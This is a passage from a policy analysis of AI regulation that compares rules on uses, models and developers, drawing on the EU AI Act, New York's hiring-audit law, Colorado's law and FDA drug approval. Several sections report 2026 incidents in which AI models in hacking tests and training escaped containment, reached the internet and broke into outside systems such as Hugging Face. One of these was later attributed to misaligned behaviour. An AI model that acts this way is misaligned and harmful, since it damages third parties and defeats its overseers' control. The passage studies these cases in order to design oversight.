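| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, if a company puts a system into service "for own use" | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents. Detailed model reports come only when a model goes on the market |
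| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Quarterly risk summaries, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers, who must also register | Quarterly risk summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Partly: its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody | Code, training data and weights, on request |

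The California and New York laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's test runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, would count. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A company might assess a model in January and retrain it a little every day in February, and by March the model could have very different abilities even though no single change was large enough to report.

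The regulators also have to take the quarterly summaries on trust, because neither law gives them the underlying test results or a way to check the summaries. The federal bill would let officials demand much more, but they would have to know which company to ask, and a company that never released its model might give them no reason to ask it.

### Stolen models and secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. Someone who steals an algorithmic secret, such as a more efficient way to train, can build new models with it. Both thefts are already illegal, but the threat of prosecution won't deter a foreign intelligence service. Rules on use can't do much to prevent either theft, because they apply to customers rather than to the thief or the company guarding the model.

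Rules on models can require developers to protect weights, as SB 1047 would have done, but they are poorly suited to protecting secrets such as training methods. A training method isn't a feature of any one model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a statute describing the dangerous methods might reveal them. Keeping a secret depends on how a company behaves, including whom it hires, who has access to which information, and whether anyone would notice an employee sabotaging its security. The duty to protect secrets would therefore probably have to fall on the company.

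Existing duties on companies are also limited here. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report the theft of a model even if nobody has been hurt yet. The state laws don't require this, because their definition of an incident doesn't cover such a theft.

### Misuse that no penalty can repair

Punishing the culprit afterwards is a reasonable response to a fake review, and even to the break-in at the logistics company if the police catch someone, but it is no remedy for a biological attack that kills thousands of people. The attackers may be dead or abroad, no court could make them pay for the damage, and people prepared to commit mass murder are hard to deter.

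In such cases somebody has to intervene before the harm occurs, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers is well placed to do so. In November 2025, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack conducted mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. These are the company's own accounts and can't include the cases it missed, but they show that a developer hosting its own model can sometimes stop misuse while it is happening.

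This is a weaker argument for regulating companies than theft or internal deployment is. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model should monitor it for misuse, which would also cover smaller hosts.

### Can a test count as a use?

Supporters of use-based rules can reply that a hacking test is a use of AI, and so is writing a company's code. The word "use" doesn't imply a customer, and the EU's phrase "for own use" supports that reading. Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

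A legislature could therefore require anyone who tests an AI system's hacking ability to isolate the test from the internet, check the isolation, and notify any victims if it fails. This would have been a good rule in 2026. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The rule would also bind Irregular directly, while a law that covered only the biggest developers would reach a testing firm only through its clients, if at all.

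But a rule like this loses much of what made use-based regulation attractive. It applies before any harm, and it regulates how developers build and test models, which Perault wanted to leave unregulated. Lawmakers would also have to foresee each dangerous activity. OpenAI's models first reached the internet without permission during training in May, so a rule about testing would have applied too late to prevent this. If lawmakers made "AI research" a regulated use, the rule would cover every university laboratory unless they exempted small ones, and with that exemption it would be very close to a rule on large companies.

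Another reply is that breaking into computers is already a crime, covered in the US mainly by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In August the security researcher Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under that law. His *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) compares the case to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program from 1988 that was also an escaped experiment.

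The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think there is a plausible case. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction even though his program had spread without further direction from him. One part of the statute covers recklessly causing damage, and a prosecutor could argue that disabling a model's safeguards and giving it hacking tasks with a link to the outside world is reckless. Victims may also be able to sue. No court has yet ruled on how to judge intent when an AI system breaks into a computer.

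Recklessness in this provision concerns the damage, and the accused must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Morris wrote a program to spread to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried, however badly, to contain its models. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would concentrate on models that people had created to commit crimes, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, but its chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. British law may have a similar gap. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya questions whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system is an offence there.

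State attorneys general have been more active. Alabama is investigating whether the break-in violated consumer protection law (The Straits Times' *US state probes OpenAI over rogue AI hack*). It also joined 14 other states in asking OpenAI to halt its internal hacking tests. Florida went to court to stop the company's frontier work unless an outside party oversees it (Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI and said that a developer's legal responsibility extends to "model testing and development" (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

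So existing law has some relevance, and the threat of a lawsuit may already be changing how companies behave. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down a risk assessment before reducing any safeguard, because the record could help them in court. But a prosecutor or a victim can act only on a break-in they know about. Two of the first three organisations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed. The public learned of the cases because Anthropic chose to announce them, and Google's stayed private for about four months.

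### Regulating the company instead

The sample clause in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing AI with broad, human-like abilities in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending would cover a well-funded newcomer before its first big training run. The figure is an illustration, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say a legislature could choose another, or count only spending on computing power.

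Ball and Ramakrishnan chose research spending as the test for which companies to regulate, partly because a company's research budget changes more slowly than its models do, and a legislator can understand it without knowing how training works. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues instead that frontier laws should depend on what a model can do. That would target the risk more precisely, but somebody would have to measure the model's abilities first, which Ball and Ramakrishnan note is hardest during training.

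Some supporters of rules on companies compare AI developers to banks. A bank provides a continuing service, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. American law therefore regulates many financial firms according to their size and other characteristics. By contrast, once a batch of a drug has shipped, hardly anything the manufacturer does can make it more dangerous. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, so it makes sense to regulate one product at a time.

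The comparison works well for a model that a developer hosts. The developer can change the model, loosen a safeguard or connect it to new tools at any time, and a mistake in one place can affect everything else the company runs. The comparison works less well for an open-weight model, which its developer no longer controls after release, like a drug that has shipped. Kwon and Casper also point out that drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the FDA before and during testing, well before a drug goes on sale. AI developers' internal work is mostly not subject to a similar requirement.

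Ball and Ramakrishnan do not settle what covered companies would have to do. The lightest version would require disclosure at regular intervals, with extra reports before any major decision that could bring a big jump in ability or a risk of severe harm. Nobody would have to decide whether an altered model counts as a new one. A stricter version might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

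These duties would suit cases like the 2026 break-ins, because a regulator could ask how a company isolates its tests and supervises its contractors. The regulator wouldn't have to decide whether the model or the people running it were at fault. Anthropic's own explanation changed from operational failure in July to misaligned behaviour in September.

But such a law would cover companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and California already had a law aimed at large developers. That law required too little of them. Arnold and Llerena note that even when an incident must be reported, the developer has to give little more than a date and a short summary. They want regulators to have the power to investigate, and to update the reporting rules as they learn. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to outside investigations by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but no law required them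 to. California has since moved in this direction. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed. He also signed laws that create a framework for independent audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

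### Who falls outside a spending threshold

Rules on companies would most obviously miss a small company with a strong model. Caputo (2025) notes that regulating large companies makes sense if larger training runs produce more capable models, but sees growing evidence that this pattern is ending. A company that finds a much cheaper way to train, or trains its model on the outputs of a better one, might approach the frontier on far less than $1 billion a year. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would catch more of these companies, but also more startups whose models pose no unusual danger. Compute thresholds have the same weakness, though it is probably milder for spending thresholds because a budget covers all of a company's research.

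Spending is at least a better measure than revenue, which SB 53 uses to define a large developer. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may hold back their best systems to keep an advantage over competitors. A developer that did this could have an enormous research budget and little revenue, and the revenue test would miss it when internal deployment mattered most.

Companies might also split up to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this kind of evasion. Banking rules include tests for common control, and courts can treat a group of companies as one. There are so few frontier developers that it would be hard to miss one suddenly splitting into several $900 million companies. Their reply seems right for sham restructuring, but it doesn't settle what to do about genuinely separate businesses, such as a testing contractor or a startup that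 takes over one part of a developer's research.

Foreign developers are a more serious problem. An American law could formally apply to China's Moonshot whenever it offered its models in the United States, but American inspectors couldn't visit the offices where it trains its models, uses them internally and keeps its secrets. A rule on use works better here, because the retail chain in Denver has to explain its rejections whether the model came from San Francisco or Beijing.

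Regulating a company also does nothing about weights it has already published. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many models behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Like Kapoor and colleagues, they fall back on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. There may not be much time to do this, because OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the hacking ability of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

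## How have laws that regulate particular uses of AI worked so far?

Rules on use are meant to get people like the job applicants in Denver fair treatment without giving employers too much paperwork. They were not designed to stop a model from escaping a hacking test. There is little evidence so far of how well they work, because the European Union has postponed most of its rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 and Colorado replaced its first law before it took effect. New York City has had a small law on hiring software since 2023, which has worked badly.

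### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses. For example, employers may not use AI to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act treats a longer list of uses as high-risk, including those in employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance and critical infrastructure, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk rules also cover AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as toys and medical devices.

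If the company that makes the retail chain's ranking software also sold it in France, it would have to manage the software's risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the product so that a person can oversee and override it. Before the first sale, it would also have to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets these requirements. For hiring software, the maker does this check itself, signs a declaration, and enters the product in an EU database. Outside assessors are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside assessment.

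The employer has lighter duties. It must follow the maker's instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the software's logs and tell applicants about it. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, its impact assessment forecast that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These estimates come from the law's proposer, and nobody can check them against experience yet because no company has had to comply with the high-risk rules.

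### How a law about uses acquired rules for models

The 2021 draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models. A company's duties depended on the intended purpose of its product, which is also how the FDA judges a drug. The developer of a general-purpose model had very few duties because it had no particular purpose to declare, so nearly all of them fell on the company that turned the model into hiring software. That company was badly placed to comply, because it couldn't describe training data it had never seen or repair a bias in a model it could reach only through the developer's servers. Engler's proposal that developers hand over the whole model was meant to fix this.

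OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, made the gap hard to ignore. The European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models in June 2023, and the final law kept a version of them. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to document their models, give the companies that build on them the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also test and secure the model, reduce any serious risks, and report serious incidents.

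The duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the main rules on high-risk uses will. This counts against the claim that rules on use are easier to write. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for model developers in under a year, but the equivalent for high-risk uses, a set of harmonised standards, wasn't ready. These standards are technical specifications that a company can follow to be confident it meets the law. Without them, the maker of a hiring tool would have had to decide for itself how accurate the tool needed to be.

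The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The final version entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The main dates are now these:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned uses, such as inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
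| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, for new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

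According to Modulos, which sells compliance software, high-risk software already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, though software used by a public authority must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterward. That is probably harder with AI software than with a toy, because AI software changes often.

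The new ban on sexual images moves the Act further from regulating AI systems by their stated purposes. Customers break the ban only if they use a system to make such images, but providers can break it without intending that use, if their system foreseeably and reproducibly generates the images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The rule for providers therefore concerns what a system can do, even though the Act is a law about uses. This was probably unavoidable, since few providers of image generators would declare making such images as their product's purpose. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports a similar approach to AI in regulated products, where a realistic way of failing can make a system high-risk whatever its maker says it is for.

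### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner whose department enforces it, told the city council that employers may use an automated tool in hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

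The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators conventionally treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies as long as it publishes the number, though it may still violate other laws. The theory was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and employers would then buy better ones.

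For this to work, applicants have to be able to find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The employers were a random sample, drawn mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined job-seeker might.

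| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents, but the other 380 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed their notices after people applied, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply. The sample also leans towards professional jobs.

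The biggest reason for caution is that the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human judgement. A New York employer could buy the same software as the retail chain in Denver, give its ranking the same weight as the interview, and be exempt. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, which suggests the law had some effect but doesn't show whether hiring became fairer.

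Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, but Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that other research had found many hiring tools below that level. It adds that lawyers may advise companies that ignoring Local Law 144 is safer than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a lawsuit could cost much more.

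Even an honest audit can mislead if it pools results from different positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for pooling results this way, and even across employers. Suppose a tool puts forward 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for cashier jobs. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each kind of job, the pooled rate is 45 percent for both sexes and the impact ratio is a perfect 1, though the ratio within each kind of job is 0.5. The paper recommends reporting the ratio for each position.

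In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right office. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, which Hoodline (2026) also reports. It relied on complaints to start a case, but applicants can't complain about being ranked by software if they don't know it happened.

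The gap between 1 and 17 suggests that a more diligent regulator could have done better with the same law. The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and a bill in the city council would create an office to handle complaints about AI. Neither would close the exemption for employers who give the score a little less weight.

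### Colorado's law, before and after

Colorado tried a much more demanding law, its 2024 AI Act. According to Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state law to impose a duty of reasonable care on the developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Employers would have needed risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system might harm and what the company is doing about it.

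Governor Jared Polis signed the Act but had doubts about it from the beginning and called for revisions before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. The legislature first delayed the start from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). In April 2026 xAI sued to block the Act. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the Act would require companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

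Colorado's attorney general then joined the other two parties in asking the court to suspend the deadlines. A magistrate judge ordered that nobody would face penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Without waiting for that ruling, senators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May. The House passed it by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

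So the 2024 Act provides no evidence on whether employers would have complied or whether applicants would have benefited. Its history does suggest that a use-based law can be hard to keep even when it is easy to pass. Regulating use also doesn't remove the constitutional risk, since the lawsuit did not involve licensing models or publishing code.

The replacement keeps the notices, explanations and human review that the applicants in Denver would get, but drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. In some respects it is stricter than New York's law. It covers an employer if the tool's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, so an employer that gives the interview equal weight can still be covered. The person who reviews a rejection must be trained, must look at the underlying evidence and may not default to the software's output. If an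 applicant sues under existing discrimination law, the court divides liability between the employer and the developer according to their fault, and neither can generally use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other.

Critics think Colorado's new law leaves out too much. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt and that individuals can't sue. The law largely exempts insurers that follow the state's separate insurance rules, most healthcare organisations (except when they hire), and medical devices that the FDA oversees.

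Enforcement is a bigger worry, given what happened in New York. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. That is sensible when an employer has forgotten a notice, but it also means a company can often wait for a letter from the attorney general before doing anything, and the department won't have the staff time to send many.

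The burden on employers was still unclear in the autumn of 2026. In August, the attorney general published draft rules on what counts as influencing a decision, what an explanation must contain and what "meaningful" human review requires. The drafts would also extend duties to companies between the original developer and the employer, according to Byte Back. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns employers that the drafts create more work than the statute suggests. The attorney general scheduled a hearing for 26 October and the law applies from 1 January, so companies would have about two months between the two.

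### Would a job advert need an impact assessment?

Opponents of use-based rules often say that these rules burden people who do nothing risky. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, an employer might have needed an impact assessment for a job advert.

Suppose the Denver retail chain opens a shop in Dallas, and a manager asks a chatbot to draft an advert for a cashier. The bill applied to companies that use AI, including general-purpose chatbots as well as specialised software. It exempted small businesses as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, but a large chain would be covered. It required a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any system that makes decisions with a "material impact" on access to employment, among other things. Drafting the advert could count as making such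 a decision, because the bill defined a decision as anything that could materially affect access to the job, and the wording of an advert can do that. For example, if the chatbot added "two years' experience required" and the manager left it in, some people wouldn't apply.

On a literal reading, the chain would plausibly have to produce both documents. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the same could be true of an employer that merely posts the advert on social media, because an algorithm selects who sees it. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, so a larger employer would be a better example. They also concede that a judge might reject such readings as absurd, and I suspect most judges would. But companies have to decide what to do before a judge rules, and a cautious lawyer would probably tell the chain to write the assessment or stop using the chatbot.

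Small differences in drafting change the answer. Under Colorado's present law the chain would have no obligations over the advert, because the law covers only tools that process personal data and excludes advertising from the decisions it regulates. New York's law wouldn't apply either, since the chatbot produces no score or ranking of applicants. The EU AI Act lists software that places targeted job adverts as high-risk, but not software that only drafts the text, so it would cover the social media example in some cases. Texas itself dropped the idea and in June 2025 enacted a much narrower law, HB 149, which prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate and requires no impact assessments from private employers.

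So a use-based law doesn't have to cover job adverts, and the absurd cases are mostly a reason to define "decision" carefully. Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objections are harder to resolve through careful drafting. An impact assessment requires an employer to answer technical questions about a model that even experts struggle to answer. Companies may respond by letting only senior managers decide who uses AI and how, although new general-purpose technologies tend to spread best when many people try them out. This explanation of how the costs would arise is plausible, but it includes no measurements of them.

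### Do rules on use intrude more than rules on models?

In 2024 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that regulating how people use AI means checking what everyone does with everything, which would require paperwork from everyone and lead naturally to "universal surveillance." He argued that the developer alone can handle a rule on the technology, which leaves everyone else free. Dean Ball quoted this argument in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and called it a serious misunderstanding.

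Ball replied that Mowshowitz had overlooked a third option, regulating conduct. Like Perault, he would rely mainly on existing laws and update them where AI creates new crimes. Ball defines a rule on use as one that singles out AI. His example was OpenAI's newly released GPT-4o. In the demonstration, a researcher pointed his phone at his own face and asked the model to guess his mood. A manager may lawfully read an employee's expression, but the EU AI Act bans using AI to do it at work, and Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now illegal in European offices. It probably was not, because the ban on sales covers only systems sold for that specific purpose, but a manager who used ChatGPT this way could well be breaking the law.

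The two disagree less than this suggests. Both dislike the European approach. A commenter, evidently the policy analyst Sam Hammond, whose remark had started the exchange, pointed out that Ball had illustrated the argument that use-based rules are too broad. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that such rules may be considerably more onerous than rules on models. The remaining dispute is whether ordinary law on conduct is enough for the most powerful models. Ball's example of 10,000 successful frauds in a day gives some reason to doubt that it is.

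Mowshowitz is right about the number of people affected. His prediction of surveillance looks much weaker given that New York's regulator hardly checked anyone. Rules on models might also be harsher than he suggests. A developer that is liable for misuse has good reason to monitor its customers and refuse borderline requests, which would affect those customers even though the law never mentioned them.

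### Letting existing agencies write the rules

Representative Sara Jacobs introduced the *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June 2026. As introduced, the bill would let any federal agency that enforces a law write rules for a use of AI if the evidence showed that the use was likely to "materially contribute" to violations of that law. Breaking such a rule would count as breaking the underlying law in civil and administrative cases. The bill therefore wouldn't need one definition of a risky decision for the whole economy.

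*Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bill to Hold AI Accountable* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the example of tenant-screening software that marks down applicants from mostly Black or Hispanic areas, even when their income and credit match those of people it accepts. Under the bill, the housing department could require landlords or vendors to test such software before use. The change could be larger for hiring, because the federal commission that enforces the main law against job discrimination can't currently issue binding rules under that law.

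The bill handles the job advert example well. In Texas, the employer would have had to work out whether its chatbot was covered. Under this bill, an agency would first have to show that drafting adverts with a chatbot is likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and ask for public comment on the question at least 60 days before proposing a rule. It would have to review each rule within three years, and at least every five years after that. An agency that found a dangerous use but decided not to write a rule would have to explain why in a public report. States could still regulate AI except where their rules conflicted with federal ones.

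The bill has some obvious gaps. It provides no money for staff, and New York's experience suggests that staff matter at least as much as legal powers. Several agencies might write overlapping rules for the same software, although the bill requires them to coordinate. It also covers only harms that federal law already forbids.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing an even narrower design in a pilot that began in October 2026 and lets an AI system prescribe medicine. Physicians review the system's work most closely at the start, less closely after 100 patients, and less closely still after 500.

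Unlike an impact assessment, this arrangement produces evidence about how the system affects patients. A rule for a single pilot is also easy to follow, because nobody has to work out whether it covers them. Negotiating such an arrangement for every use of a general-purpose model would be impractical, but the approach may suit the minority of uses where mistakes injure people and an expert can check the work.

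Samples of 100 and 500 patients are small, however. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). After 500 patients without a case, it could still be about 0.6 percent. A harm that affects one patient in a thousand would more likely than not be missed in the first 500. Missing such a harm may be acceptable if it is a mild rash from a skin cream. For a drug with rare but fatal side effects, Utah would need many more patients before it reduced the physicians' role.

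## How does FDA approval work, and what would an AI agency copy from it?

Like Utah's prescribing pilot, drug trials start with a few closely watched patients and add more as the evidence improves. But a drug company needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new drug to anyone, and again before it can sell the drug. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually want something like the second permission. They disagree about how much to copy of the FDA's other work, which includes negotiating how companies test their drugs, approving the wording of labels and collecting reports of side effects.

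### From animal tests to the pharmacy

Before testing a new migraine drug on people, a company tests it on animals and sends the FDA an Investigational New Drug application. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the application must include the animal results, a plan for the human study, the lead researcher's qualifications and the approval of an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether a study treats its volunteers ethically. The trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

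Human trials usually have three phases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the British research institute, gives their typical size and length:

| Phase | Volunteers | Length | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100, often healthy | Several months | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred people with the condition | Up to two years | Does it work, and what are the side effects? |
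| 3 | Up to 3,000 people with the condition | One to four years | Does it still work in a larger group, and what rarer reactions appear? |

The company and the FDA agree in advance on a trial's endpoint, the measure used to judge whether the drug worked. For a migraine drug, it might be the number of days with a headache each month. Agreeing beforehand stops the company from measuring 20 things and reporting the one that improved. Some endpoints, like survival in many cancers, take years to observe, so the FDA sometimes accepts a quicker substitute, such as whether the tumour shrinks.

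If the trials go well, the company submits a New Drug Application with the results, a description of how and where it will make the drug, and a proposed label. FDA staff analyse the data themselves and can inspect the company's records and factories. They may consult a committee of outside experts, though they don't have to follow its advice. They weigh the benefits against the risks for the patients who would take the drug. Hair loss might be an acceptable side effect in a cancer drug but not in a migraine drug. The FDA can approve the drug, approve it with conditions (such as further trials or limits on distribution), or refuse and ask for more evidence. Doctors can read on the final label what the drug is for, how much to give and what the trials found.

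Many drugs are approved faster than this through four quicker routes the FDA has added since 1987. These can involve a shorter review or an endpoint that takes less time to reach. The FDA intended these routes for unusually promising drugs, but AI Now reports that 60 percent of new drugs in 2019 used at least one. An AI agency with a fast track should expect most developers to ask for it.

Even if none of 3,000 people who take a drug suffers a given harm, the true rate could be about one in 1,000, and a popular drug may have millions of users. So the FDA keeps collecting evidence after approval. The company must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, doctors can send reports too, and the FDA searches health records for patterns. It can require more studies, ask for a new warning on the label or take the drug off the market.

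The FDA is much weaker after it approves a drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites research on the drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. The likely reason is that a company has to finish the earlier trials before it can sell a drug, while a study of a drug already on the market is more likely to bring it bad news than extra revenue.

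### Medical devices and the 510(k) shortcut

The FDA treats medical devices, including medical software, somewhat differently. It sorts them into three classes by risk. Class I includes simple products such as elastic bandages, Class II covers medium-risk devices, and Class III covers those that could do severe harm if they failed, such as pacemakers. A new Class III device generally needs full approval, with evidence from trials.

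The Ada Lovelace Institute illustrates this with an imaginary program that guides a robotic arm to take blood. The developer proposes a trial in 15 clinics with 50 patients each, and aims to show that the program is 98 percent accurate and shortens waiting times. It also submits a list of changes it expects to make to the software later. If the FDA accepts the list, the developer can make those changes without a new approval, but it would need one for a new use. An AI agency would need a similar rule, because developers change AI models far more often than drug companies change drugs.

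Most Class II devices that need a review take a shortcut called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, often without a new trial in patients. For software, this shortcut matters more than the full route, because only about 2 percent of medical software is in Class III. The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless uses the full Class III route as its model for AI.

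The weakness of the shortcut is "predicate creep". If each device only has to resemble the previous one, small differences can add up over several generations to a product quite unlike the one the FDA originally examined. The same could happen with AI models. Suppose an agency skipped full testing for any model that scored no more than 5 percent higher than its predecessor on a test of hacking ability. After ten such releases, the score could be 63 percent higher, even though no single increase had looked important. An agency could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one it had tested in full.

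### The laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962

At first, sellers did not have to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned the sale of adulterated and mislabelled products between states. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes the case of Clark Stanley, who paid a $20 fine after government chemists tested his Snake Oil Liniment in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil.

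In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison also used as antifreeze. It sold the mixture without testing it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But a company could go ahead if the FDA didn't object within a fixed period.

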